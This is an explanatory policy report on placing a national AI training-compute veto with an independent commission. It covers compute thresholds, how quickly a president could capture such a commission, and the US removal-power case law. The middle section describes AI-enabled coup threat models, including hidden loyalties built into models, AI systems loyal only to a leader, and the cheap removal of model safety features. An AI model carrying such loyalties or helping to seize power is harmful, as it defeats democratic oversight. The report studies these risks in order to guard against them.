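# Independent Regulatory Commissions as Holders of a National AI Compute Veto

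## What is a compute veto, and why give it to an independent commission?

A compute veto is the legal power to refuse permission for an AI training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. US law does not yet include this power. If Congress created it, the holder could decide which companies and parts of government may build the strongest models. A president who held it alone could block every rival and answer to nobody for their own runs. One possible safeguard is to give the power to an independent regulatory commission, a multi-member agency whose members Congress meant to protect from being fired at will by the president.

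In the United States, that protection has lost most of its legal basis. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), struck down removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, thinks other commissions with executive power will likely lose theirs too, though the Federal Reserve, the central bank, has kept its own. Anyone drafting a statute for an AI commission therefore cannot simply copy the FTC's.

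### Why a regulator can find and measure a large run

A developer trains a model by running a huge body of text and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and nudging those numbers until the network's predictions improve. More computation gives better predictions, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed case for regulating AI through its hardware, describes the relation as a power law, in which each doubling of the computation lowers the model's error by a roughly constant proportion. Developers have therefore used far more computation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold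 rise.

The size of a run, in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second and may reach 40 per cent of that over a long run. At this rate, 20,000 H100s need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, the number Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

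Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator can control hardware in ways that it cannot control the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. A chip serves a limited number of users, and whoever physically holds it can shut the others out, by unplugging it if necessary. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make them. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML built the lithography machines on which TSMC depends. Belfield finds that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each controlled item in the nuclear trade.

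Those market shares date from 2020 to 2023. The sample company log in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists Google's and Amazon's own chips alongside Nvidia's, so a regulator who watched only Nvidia's customers would miss much of the compute.

The buildings, however, have become harder to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues gave as an example of an AI supercomputer, draws a little over 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts; San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI, a research group, finds such sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and often infers their power from the cooling equipment it can see. It estimates that about 80 per cent of its figures are within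 a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A commission with a right of entry should do better than outsiders with no legal powers.

Finding a data centre is easier than detecting a particular training run inside it, because a data centre runs many workloads at once. If New Carlisle's whole capacity fed H100s at the smaller cluster's power use per chip, it would power about 800,000 of them, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in under four days. Satellites could not distinguish that run from a week of ordinary customer traffic. The commission would need the operator's own records and some way to catch false ones. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours and purpose, and that auditors check the logs. They consider the plain version of their scheme too easy to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even against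 companies that try hard to deceive. But 6 per cent of the hypothetical 800,000 chips could still complete a 10^26 run in about two months.

The regulator's task also gets harder over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Another Epoch AI estimate suggests that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's total. A growing number of organisations could therefore reach any fixed number of operations. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation each year. Sastry and colleagues respond that, as long as greater scale keeps improving models, the most capable ones will still come from the few developers with the most hardware. For a commission worried that one person might gain an exclusive lead, the gap between the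 leader and everyone else matters more than the absolute level of ability.

### What the veto would consist of

A working veto needs a threshold, an application, a decision and a means of enforcement. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations and the European Union's AI Act set one of 10^25, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. All three specified duties for developers above the threshold, such as reports, tests and safety plans, but none made developers wait for permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect because most risks rise continuously, while a threshold applies at a single point. Existing thresholds also count only training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of these regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference, the running of a model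 after its training.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers limits based instead on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Operation counts also suit a veto better because a developer can state them before the run begins, but can only forecast the loss.

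Belfield describes how a requirement to notify the government could grow into a requirement to apply for approval. At first, a company would only tell the government that it plans a large run. Later, it would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators must. The case would cover the expected abilities and risks, protection against theft, and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it. In the last stage, regulators would have to approve the run before it starts, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Belfield thinks the burden would be modest because only a few companies attempt such runs, once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks.

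The decision can follow either of two default rules, and the choice matters because it determines what happens to a run if the commission does not act. A consent rule blocks the run until the commission approves it, while an objection rule lets the run go ahead unless the commission objects. Belfield's final step is a consent rule.

Belfield proposes that regulators halt runs that break the rules, penalise the developers and data centres responsible, and deny chips to uncooperative companies. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could cut off customers who lack a permit. Sastry and colleagues also describe a more ambitious mechanism, in which chips would start a large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. They call such mechanisms speculative and unproven. Until engineers build them, a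 commission will depend on inspectors, courts and police to enforce a refusal.

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating the finished product, as governments do in most industries, would be simpler but insufficient for the gravest risks. Thieves can copy a trained model and run it on comparatively little hardware, and a developer can do harm with a model that it never releases. The second problem is especially serious when the suspect is a government. A president who wanted a powerful model for private ends would have no reason to sell it, so a check at release would never apply.

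### The danger the commission is meant to meet

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of what those private ends might be. Anyone who seizes power, or holds on to it unlawfully, has always needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to run ministries. Their power to refuse is one of the oldest protections a state has. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that protection. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to the leader. Someone inside a developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group might get sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

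A compute veto most directly affects sole use, because whoever decides on large training runs decides who may catch up. It is a weaker tool against hidden loyalties, because developers can cheaply change a model's behaviour after training. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with $200 and a single chip. A president who already had a strong model could alter it to serve him or her personally while staying far below the compute threshold.

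The veto is also dangerous in itself. Sastry and colleagues concede that a shared right to block large runs would make it harder for anyone to act alone, but could "concentrate enormous power" in each party that holds it. A government might create the veto for sound public safety reasons and find that it had built the tool a would-be autocrat needs. This danger is the argument for keeping the veto out of the head of government's control. A commission would have to prevent three distinct abuses.

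The most obvious risk is favouritism. A president could get their own run, or an ally's, approved on a safety case that would be rejected from any other applicant. Under a consent rule, a majority of commissioners must agree to this, so members who refuse are a real obstacle. Under an objection rule, the run goes ahead if the commission fails to act, including when it has no members.

The two defaults have the opposite effect when a president wants to block a rival's run. Under a consent rule, the president can deny compute to a competitor, or to a company that has displeased the White House, just by leaving the commission unable to decide. Under an objection rule, someone has to vote against the applicant. Neither default protects against both abuses, and a president who wanted an exclusive lead would want both to block rivals and to let a favored run through.

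Finally, a president may have a model trained without asking the commission. The army or an intelligence agency could start a run in a government data centre, or a friendly company could start one after a quiet promise that nobody will prosecute. The commission never votes on such a run, so its members' independence helps only if they can learn of the run and have some means to stop it. Sastry and colleagues note that disclosure may be especially sensitive for government data centres, above all military ones. A statute that exempted these data centres would leave the largest gap in oversight where the danger is greatest.

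### What makes a commission independent

The FTC, as Congress designed it, has most of the features of an independent commission. Five commissioners share its powers. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and each serves for seven years. The terms are staggered, so the seats open one at a time. Under what lawyers call a partisan-balance rule, no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president chooses the chair from among the commissioners.

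These parts depended on for-cause removal. The FTC's statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Congressional Research Service reports that most protected agencies have the same or a similar formula. Policy disagreement is not one of these grounds. Under at-will removal, the president can dismiss a commissioner for any reason or none, which badly weakens the other parts. A seven-year term means little if the president can end it at any time. The limit on party members still applies, but the president can dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty.

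Vacancies matter because a commission cannot act without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Some commissions, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, have a quorum set by statute, but many do not. Some agencies also have their own funding, from fees or other income, so neither the president nor Congress can control them through the annual budget. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours a five-member body for AI and raises the possibility of charging its costs to the AI companies. That would free it from the annual budget but risk making it dependent on the companies.

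The most natural models are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Reserve. Sunstein uses the NRC as an example of a multi-member independent agency, in contrast to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head and sits within the executive branch. The NRC's work is also the closest match, since it licenses a small number of very expensive and potentially catastrophic projects before they operate, largely on technical evidence that the applicant supplies. But presidents seldom have much to gain personally from the licence of a particular reactor, whereas they have a great deal to gain from low interest rates before an election. Congress gave the Federal Reserve's governors fixed terms, for-cause removal and funding outside the annual budget largely to protect their decisions from that temptation. An AI commission would do licensing work like the NRC's, but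 presidents would be tempted to interfere as they are with the Federal Reserve. It would also need broader authority than the NRC, which does not license the Navy's reactors.

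## How do staggered terms and for-cause removal slow a takeover of the commission?

A president controls a commission once a majority of its members will vote as the White House wants. Staggered terms limit how many seats open in any one year, and for-cause removal stops the president from opening more by dismissing members. The president therefore has to wait for a majority, and anyone can calculate how long from the statute. The NRC has probably lost its removal protection since *Slaughter*, but its figures still show what Congress intended and how the same design could work in a country whose constitution permits such protection.

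### The wait under full protection

The NRC has five members with five-year terms. *Establishment and transfers*, the section of the U.S. Code that created the commission, sets 1 July as the start of every term. Congress gave the first five members terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so one term has expired each summer since. A president who takes office on 20 January can fill a first seat after about 5 months, a second after 17, and a third, which makes a majority, after 29.

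The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act lets no more than one term end in any two-year period, and the Federal Reserve says terms end on 31 January of even-numbered years. Presidents take office in odd-numbered years, so seats open about 12, 36, 60 and 84 months into a presidency. A president therefore appoints the fourth governor, and completes a majority, after about seven years.

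If the first seat opens after *f* months and another follows every *s* months, filling a majority of *m* seats takes *f* + (*m* − 1) × *s* months. For the NRC that is 5 + 2 × 12 = 29 months, and for the Federal Reserve 12 + 3 × 24 = 84 months. The spacing between openings matters more than the size of the board. A seven-member NRC with one seat still opening each summer would delay a takeover by only one more year.

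The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, counted from September 1914 under the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission established; membership; vacancies; seal*. One seat opens each September for five years, then none opens for two. Because of this uneven schedule, a president waits 32 to 56 months for a third seat, depending on where in the cycle the inauguration falls.

For a compute veto, the time a president has left in office after appointing a majority of the commission matters most. Under the NRC's schedule of terms, a president has about 19 months of a four-year term left, long enough for several large training runs. Under the Federal Reserve's schedule, a president gets no majority in a first term and has one for only the last year of a second.

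These figures assume that every member serves a full term, that the Senate confirms replacements immediately, and that the president starts with no allies on the commission, but each of these assumptions is often wrong.

### Resignations and inherited allies

An early resignation does not always help the president. If the NRC member whose term ends in the first summer leaves in January, the president fills that seat five months sooner but still waits 29 months to fill a third. The president gains much more when a member whose term ends later resigns.

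| | NRC pattern | Federal Reserve pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Seats needed for a majority | 3 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| No early departures | 29 months | 84 months |
| One member with a late-ending term resigns on inauguration day | 17 months | 60 months |
| Two such members resign | 5 months | 36 months |
| At-will removal | As long as the Senate takes | As long as the Senate takes |

A president can appoint a majority of the Federal Reserve Board in a first term if two members resign. Bednar (2018), in *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions*, found that at 22 of the 24 commissions surveyed, a replacement serves only the rest of the departed member's term. This rule keeps the terms staggered, but the president still fills the vacant seat.

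*Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis 2008) provides the best historical evidence. It measured how long presidents from Harding to George W. Bush took to win control of twelve commissions. On average, presidents needed 26 months to appoint a majority themselves, but only nine or ten months to have a majority from their own party. The wait for a party majority was 13 to 14 months when a president succeeded someone from the other party, and one or two months when the predecessor was from the same party.

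The relevant majority depends on how commissioners vote. If they follow the president who appointed them, the 26-month figure applies. Devins and Lewis argue that since about 1980 commissioners have increasingly followed their party, which makes the shorter figures more realistic. If commissioners vote by party, a president can inherit control from a predecessor of the same party, and a re-elected president already has it.

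Staggered terms delay a new president's majority after a change of party, and outgoing presidents can lengthen the delay. A new president who inherits an NRC with two allies and three opponents needs one opponent's seat to open to gain a majority, which happens 5, 17 or 29 months after inauguration. Devins and Lewis found that departing presidents tend to give their own partisans the terms that last longest into the next administration. Opposition members also stay longer. On average they leave about four and a half months before their terms end, compared with eleven months for members of the president's party. Carter never obtained a party majority at the NRC. Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of twenty months to obtain majorities across the commissions, partly because the Senate had become slower to confirm nominees.

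A president can gain some control of a commission before appointing a majority of its members. The president chooses the NRC's chair from among the sitting members and can replace the chair at any time, and the chair supervises the staff, distributes the work and spends the budget. Phillips, in a study of commission chairs, finds that most commissions have a strong chair and that ordinary members have statutory authority to restrict the chair at fewer than one in five. A chair of an AI commission who was friendly to the president could not grant a permit alone, but could assign weak staff to one application and delay work on another.

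### What counts as cause

The NRC and FTC statutes list inefficiency, neglect of duty, and malfeasance in office as causes for removal but don't define them. In ordinary legal use, inefficiency means doing the job badly or wastefully, neglect of duty means failing to do it, and malfeasance in office means wrongdoing in the post, such as taking a bribe for a permit. A commissioner who reads a safety case and votes to refuse the run has done the job, even if the refusal annoys the president. As Devins and Lewis recount, Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the FTC because the two men did not think alike, which is not one of the three causes.

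The protection commissioners get depends on how the removal clause is worded. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and administration*, which covers the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, allows removal "only for" the three causes. The NRC and FTC clauses lack the word "only", so a president could argue that other reasons are allowed. The Federal Reserve Act requires "cause" without listing any, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it to require notice and a chance to reply, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

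For-cause protection also works only if courts enforce it quickly. In *Dismantling Independence*, a study for the Partnership for Public Service, Piper counted 20 members with this protection whom President Trump had fired or tried to fire in little more than a year. They served on 12 of the 17 full-time bodies whose members had it. Most were out of office while they sued.

### The same sum with at-will removal

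Under at-will removal, the president can dismiss every opponent on the first day in office instead of waiting for their terms to end. Filling the seats still requires a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, so the wait for a majority of new appointees falls from 29 or 84 months to however long the Senate takes to confirm them.

A friendly Senate can confirm nominees quickly. Devins and Lewis report that it confirmed each of Reagan's first five new commission nominees in less than a month. But confirmations are often delayed even when the Senate doesn't reject anyone. President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in 2025. In December 2026 the commission still had only two members, both Republicans, and the White House was hurrying to get a third confirmed before Democrats took control of Congress in January (Godoy 2026, *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*).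 The president had withdrawn an earlier nomination in November.

The Senate is therefore the main remaining check on a takeover. Whether it can prevent one depends on what the sitting members can do while seats are empty.

### Quorum rules decide whether firing is enough

The NRC needs at least three members present to act. If a president's firings leave only two members, the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms a third. Piper found that firings similarly left the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, without a quorum and unable to decide cases for several months.

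The FTC has no such minimum. By statute, a vacancy does not impair the powers of the remaining commissioners. The agency's rule once required three members for a quorum, but the Federal Trade Commission's *Quorums* (2005) changed the number to a majority of those sitting and not recused. The law firm Reed Smith, in *And then there were two*, reads this to mean that two commissioners, or even one, can act for the whole body. Piper reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission fell from five members to one, who continued to issue safety standards and settle cases.

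At a body like the FTC, a president with a single ally on the commission can give that ally control by firing everyone else, without any help from the Senate. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that within days of *Slaughter*, the two Republicans left at the FTC released a statement on AI policy that closely tracked the White House's agenda. They may have agreed with all of it, but the commission had no members from the other party who could dissent.

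Even the NRC's quorum rule can be circumvented, because the commission acts by a majority of the members present, so two votes out of three suffice. A president with two allies and three opponents on the commission could fire two of the opponents and keep the third to maintain a quorum. The two allies could then outvote the remaining opponent. That opponent could break the quorum by resigning or staying away, although the president might call an absence neglect of duty.

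A legislature can prevent a minority of commissioners from acting for the whole commission by requiring, in the statute, the votes of at least a majority of all seats. Without such a rule, a majority of a quorum can bind the body. In *FTC v. Flotill* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FTC order even though only three of five commissioners had taken part and only two had agreed. The statute should also set the quorum. The FTC lowered its own quorum, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, and a captured AI commission could do the same.

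Rules on delegation need the same care. A Federal Trade Commission rule lets a commissioner or the general counsel take limited steps, such as accepting a settlement, when the commission has no quorum. If an AI commission's staff could issue permits without a quorum, emptying the commission would give control of the veto to whoever chose the general counsel.

### Holdover service and acting members

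A president can also empty a commission without firing anyone. The NRC's statute has no holdover provision, which would let members stay after their terms end until successors arrive. If the president nominates nobody, a full NRC drops to four members after 5 months, three after 17 and two after 29. It then loses its quorum, on the same day that a president who filled each vacancy would have gained a majority. For-cause removal protection does not prevent this.

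Holdover service keeps a seat filled after its term expires. FTC commissioners and Federal Reserve governors stay until their successors qualify, and Bednar found some form of the rule at 20 of 24 commissions, nine of which limited its length. Holdover can also slow a takeover, because a Senate hostile to the president can keep the president's opponent in place by refusing to confirm anyone else. But a president can also leave a compliant member in an expired seat to avoid a new confirmation. For the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the U.S. Code permits holdover only when a departure would leave the board without a quorum. That narrower rule suits an AI commission better than unrestricted holdover or none.

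The remaining shortcut is to fill the seats with acting members, who do not need Senate confirmation. The Vacancies Act lets presidents appoint temporary officials across most of the executive branch, but it does not apply to members of multi-member boards that govern independent establishments, as GAO's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* explains. President Trump still tried this shortcut in 2025 at two small foreign aid bodies, the Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation. *Can the President Appoint Principal Officers Without the Senate?* (O'Connell, 2025) describes how he moved to remove their board members and named Pete Marocco an acting member of each board. Marocco then chose himself to run both bodies.

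The government bases its defence on the Justice Department's *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation*, in which the department argues that the president may name acting members because he has a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. O'Connell replies that this power would let a president create vacancies and then bypass the Senate at will. Courts have mostly sided with O'Connell. The district court in *Aviel v. Gor* held that members of the Inter-American Foundation's board may take office only as Article II of the Constitution provides. Before that ruling, an appeals court found by two votes to one that the president had not properly installed Marocco (The Washington Times, 2025).

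Courts may rule too late to protect a compute veto from an improper appointment. *RDI v Marocco* (2026) declared Marocco's appointment as chair of the African Development Foundation unlawful, but only about a year after he took over. The ruling also favored the government on the plaintiffs' challenge to his actions as a board member and president. Under the U.S. Code, the acts of someone who improperly holds a vacant office can be void, but the Justice Department disputes that this penalty applies to boards. An acting commissioner could approve a training run that finished months before any judge ruled, and the developer would still have the model even if a court cancelled the permit.

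### What the partisan-balance rule adds

If a five-member commission can have at most three members from one party, the president's party can hold a majority but cannot take the other two seats. The rule's value depends on who fills those two seats. Devins and Lewis found that recent opposition members were committed partisans, not the turncoats they had suspected presidents of choosing. Opposition senators secured these appointments by holding up other nominees until the president accepted people the senators trusted.

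That bargain depends on the president wanting to fill the seats, and no statute requires the president to fill them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked whether the president would appoint Democrats to independent commissions. Piper found that 23 of the 33 full-time boards had a partisan-balance rule but that nine now had no opposition members. Law360's *Trump Pick Sets Stage For More Fights Over FCC's Power* describes the same approach at the Federal Communications Commission, where the White House moved to fill the third Republican seat and left a minority seat empty.

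Removing a commission's two minority members takes away scrutiny as well as votes. Every NRC member has a statutory right to all information relevant to the job. Minority members of an AI commission with the same right could read the safety case behind a suspicious approval, publish a dissent and tell Congress. They could not outvote a captured majority, but they would make favouritism harder to hide. Without for-cause protection, though, the president could dismiss them for speaking up. Bednar pointed to this weakness in 2018, when eight of the 24 commissions had a partisan-balance rule but no for-cause protection.

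### How the default rule changes the result

A president may end up with an emptied commission, which lacks a quorum, or a captured one, which has a quorum and a loyal majority. The consequences depend on whether the law uses a consent rule or an objection rule.

| | Emptied commission | Captured commission |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | No run may start | The president's allies get approval; rivals do not |
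| Objection rule | Every run may start | Rivals meet objections; the president's allies do not |

The default matters a great deal while the commission has too few members to act, but hardly at all once the president has captured it. That first stage exists only if the statute sets a fixed quorum. If a single ally can act alone, as at the FTC, a president can skip it.

With a fixed quorum, the consent rule guards against favouritism but not against the blocking of rivals. Emptying the commission would also stop the president's own side, but a president could first secure one approval, wait for the ally to finish training and then empty the commission. Competitors could no longer lawfully attempt a run above the threshold, and the ally would keep its lead until better algorithms let others catch up without crossing the threshold.

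Under the objection rule, a run goes ahead unless the commission votes to block it. An empty commission therefore can't stop the runs of the president's rivals, but it can't stop those of the president's allies either. For the same reason, a lone opponent on the commission can't stop a run by breaking the quorum.

A statute could require the commission's consent for government runs but let private runs proceed unless the commission objects. A president could then not use an empty commission to license the army's own run or to shut out a private competitor. A company friendly to the president could still proceed, because its run would count as private.

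Staggered terms and for-cause removal don't stop a run that the commission never hears of. Long terms and for-cause removal help a little, because members who expect to stay can press the staff for an inspection without fearing for their jobs. If the members are fired and their seats are left empty, no one on the commission can request an inspection.

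## How did US courts first allow and then restrict protected commissioners, 1926 to 2025?

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officials but mentions only one way of removing them, impeachment by Congress. The Supreme Court has therefore had to infer whether Congress may protect a commissioner from dismissal. In 1926 it sided with the president, between 1935 and 1988 it gave Congress increasing freedom to protect commissioners, and from 2010 it took that freedom back. For most of the century Congress could have created a compute commission with protected members, though what the commission could safely do kept changing.

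### A postmaster in Portland

Frank Myers became postmaster of Portland, Oregon, in 1917, for a term of four years. An 1876 statute required the president to get the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster as well as to appoint one. In February 1920 the Postmaster General dismissed Myers on President Wilson's instructions, without seeking the Senate's consent. Myers sued for $8,838.71 in lost salary, and his estate continued the case after his death.

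The Supreme Court ruled against Myers's estate in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice Taft, a former president, started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power. Taft reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so he has to act through subordinates and be able to dismiss those he can no longer answer for. Taft thought a Senate veto over dismissals intrudes more than a veto over appointments, because a president can replace a rejected nominee but usually learns of a serving officer's failings before the senators do.

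The Court had to decide only whether the Senate could have a share in removing a postmaster. Taft's opinion went much further, and *Myers v. United States*, an encyclopedia entry by Gordon, calls it a broad construction of Article II. Taft accepted that a president may not properly influence how an official decides an individual case after a hearing, but thought the president could dismiss the official afterwards for having decided unwisely. On that view, a president in 1927 could not properly have told a compute commissioner how to vote on an application, but could have fired the commissioner afterwards for rejecting the application, and the other commissioners would have known this when they voted on the next one.

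Three justices dissented. Justice McReynolds argued that dismissing an officer is an executive act but setting the conditions for dismissal is a legislative one. A hangman carries out an execution, but the legislature decides when and how. McReynolds also pointed out that no president had appointed or removed a postmaster in the republic's first 47 years. In 1925 the Postmaster General still controlled about 35,800 of the country's 51,000 postmasters.

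Taft answered the point about postmasters by saying that Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under someone below the president, and may then restrict the head's power to fire them. This exception would have been of little use to a compute commission, because its members would have had secure jobs but worked under a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss at will.

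### The FTC and the "quasi" powers

Nine years later the Court allowed much of what Taft's opinion had seemed to rule out. President Hoover had reappointed William Humphrey to the FTC for a term ending in September 1938. In July 1933 Franklin Roosevelt asked Humphrey to resign, saying that he wanted to choose his own commissioners and meant no criticism of Humphrey's work. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in October. Until he died the following February, Humphrey insisted that he still held the office. His executor sued for about four months' pay.

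In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court answered two questions, the first being whether the FTC's statute limited the president's power to remove commissioners, since it listed three causes for removal without excluding others. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the Court had read the same words in a customs statute and found that the president could still dismiss appraisers for other reasons. But customs appraisers had no fixed term, so treating the list as complete would have given them jobs for life. FTC commissioners served seven-year terms, and the Court held that a definite term together with a list of causes showed that Congress meant the list to be complete. A compute commission with fixed terms could have relied on the same reading even if its statute did not say that members could be removed "only" for the listed causes.

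The harder question was whether the Constitution allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove commissioners. The Court confined *Myers* to "purely executive officers" and held that for other officers the answer depends on the character of the office. It described the FTC's work as mainly quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial. Congress had banned "unfair methods of competition" without defining them, and the FTC filled in the details, much as a legislature would. It also investigated industries and reported to Congress. To enforce the ban, it issued a complaint, held a hearing, made written findings and ordered the offender to stop, much as a court would. The Court reasoned that Congress could require such an agency to work independently of the president, and that a commissioner whom the president can fire at will is unlikely to defy the president.

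Solicitor General Reed had warned the Court that these labels would not separate commissions from ordinary government. Cabinet departments also decided disputes over immigration, customs duties, pensions and public land, and the president could fire their heads at will. The Court replied, in effect, that the FTC stood outside the executive department altogether. That answer was weak because it let Congress make an executive task non-executive by giving it to a different body. But Reed conceded that his own position would also let the president dismiss members of the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, and the justices would not accept that.

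A compute commission would have fitted most of the Court's 1935 description of the FTC. It would turn a general standard of acceptable safety into detailed rules, decide applications on a written record and report to Congress. Sending inspectors into data centres and shutting down unlawful runs look more like police work. The Court left offices between the postmaster and the FTC in what it called a "field of doubt". The original FTC's members also chose their own chair, a safeguard the agency later lost. This prevented a new president from putting an ally in charge of the staff on the first day.

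### Protection that Congress forgot to write

The three members of the War Claims Commission decided claims by former internees, prisoners of war and religious organisations for injuries and losses in the Second World War. President Eisenhower fired one of them, Myron Wiener, whom Truman had appointed, in December 1953. He gave almost the same reason as Roosevelt had, that he wanted to choose his own personnel. Unlike the statute in Roosevelt's case, the commission's statute had no removal clause.

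The Supreme Court still ruled for Wiener in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). It inferred Congress's intent from the job Congress had given the commission, which was to decide each claim on the evidence and the law, with no review of its awards by any other official or court. The Court reasoned that since the president could not tell the members how to decide a claim, Congress could hardly have meant them to work under the threat of dismissal.

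If Congress had created a compute commission without a removal clause, the commissioners could have cited *Wiener* to argue that they were still protected. The argument would have been strongest if the commission only decided applications on evidence. Even then, it would have been less certain than Wiener's own case, because a war claim concerns a past injury, while a training permit requires a forecast of danger and a judgment about how much of it the country should accept.

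Myers, Humphrey's executor and Wiener all sued for money, and none of these suits put anyone back in office. Humphrey died before the Court ruled. Wiener waited four and a half years for a ruling, and the War Claims Commission had been abolished four years before it came. A president willing to lose in court could therefore have removed a commissioner and owed only back pay. The rulings protected sitting commissioners mainly because later presidents chose to respect them. Justice Kagan wrote in 2025 that no president since the 1950s had tried to remove an officer from a classic independent agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

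### Why Congress cannot do the firing

A legislature that distrusts the president might want to keep the power of dismissal for itself. Congress had done this with the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office. The president appointed the Comptroller General, but only Congress could remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing one of several listed causes. Under a 1985 deficit-reduction law, when the forecast deficit exceeded a set limit, the Comptroller General would review two budget offices' estimates and specify spending cuts that the president had to order.

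The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, except by impeachment, because Congress would then control their execution. The Comptroller General's claim to act independently made no difference. Congress therefore could not have protected a compute veto from the president by making commissioners answer to Congress or by giving the veto to the Comptroller General's audit office.

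Some of the Court's reasoning was also awkward for commissions. The Comptroller General had to interpret a statute and use judgment in applying it, which the Court called executing the law. A commissioner who decides whether a safety case meets a statutory standard does much the same. The Court also thought that "inefficiency", "neglect of duty" and "malfeasance" were broad enough for Congress to remove a Comptroller General for many actual or perceived failures to follow its wishes. A president could try to read the same words as broadly to remove a commissioner.

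Congress expected a challenge to the 1985 law, so it included a substitute procedure in case a court struck down the Comptroller General's role. The two budget offices would then report to a joint committee, and Congress would vote on the cuts itself. The Court applied this procedure as written. A compute statute could likewise specify who, if anyone, holds the veto after a court strikes down the commissioners' protection.

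### Morrison and the widest protection

The test most favorable to removal protections came from a case about a prosecutor. A 1978 ethics law let a panel of three judges appoint an independent counsel, at the Attorney General's request, to investigate senior officials. One counsel, Alexia Morrison, investigated whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department lawyer, had misled Congress in a dispute over environmental records. Only the Attorney General could fire her, and only for good cause. Olson argued that this restriction was unconstitutional.

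In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold removal protection for Morrison, an independent counsel. Prosecution is plainly executive work, so she should have lost if *Humphrey's Executor* protected only quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial officials. The Court stopped sorting officials into these categories and asked instead whether the limit on removal impeded the president in performing his constitutional duties. It found that the limit did not, because Morrison was an inferior officer with a narrow assignment and no power to make policy. The Attorney General also decided whether to request a counsel and could fire one for misconduct.

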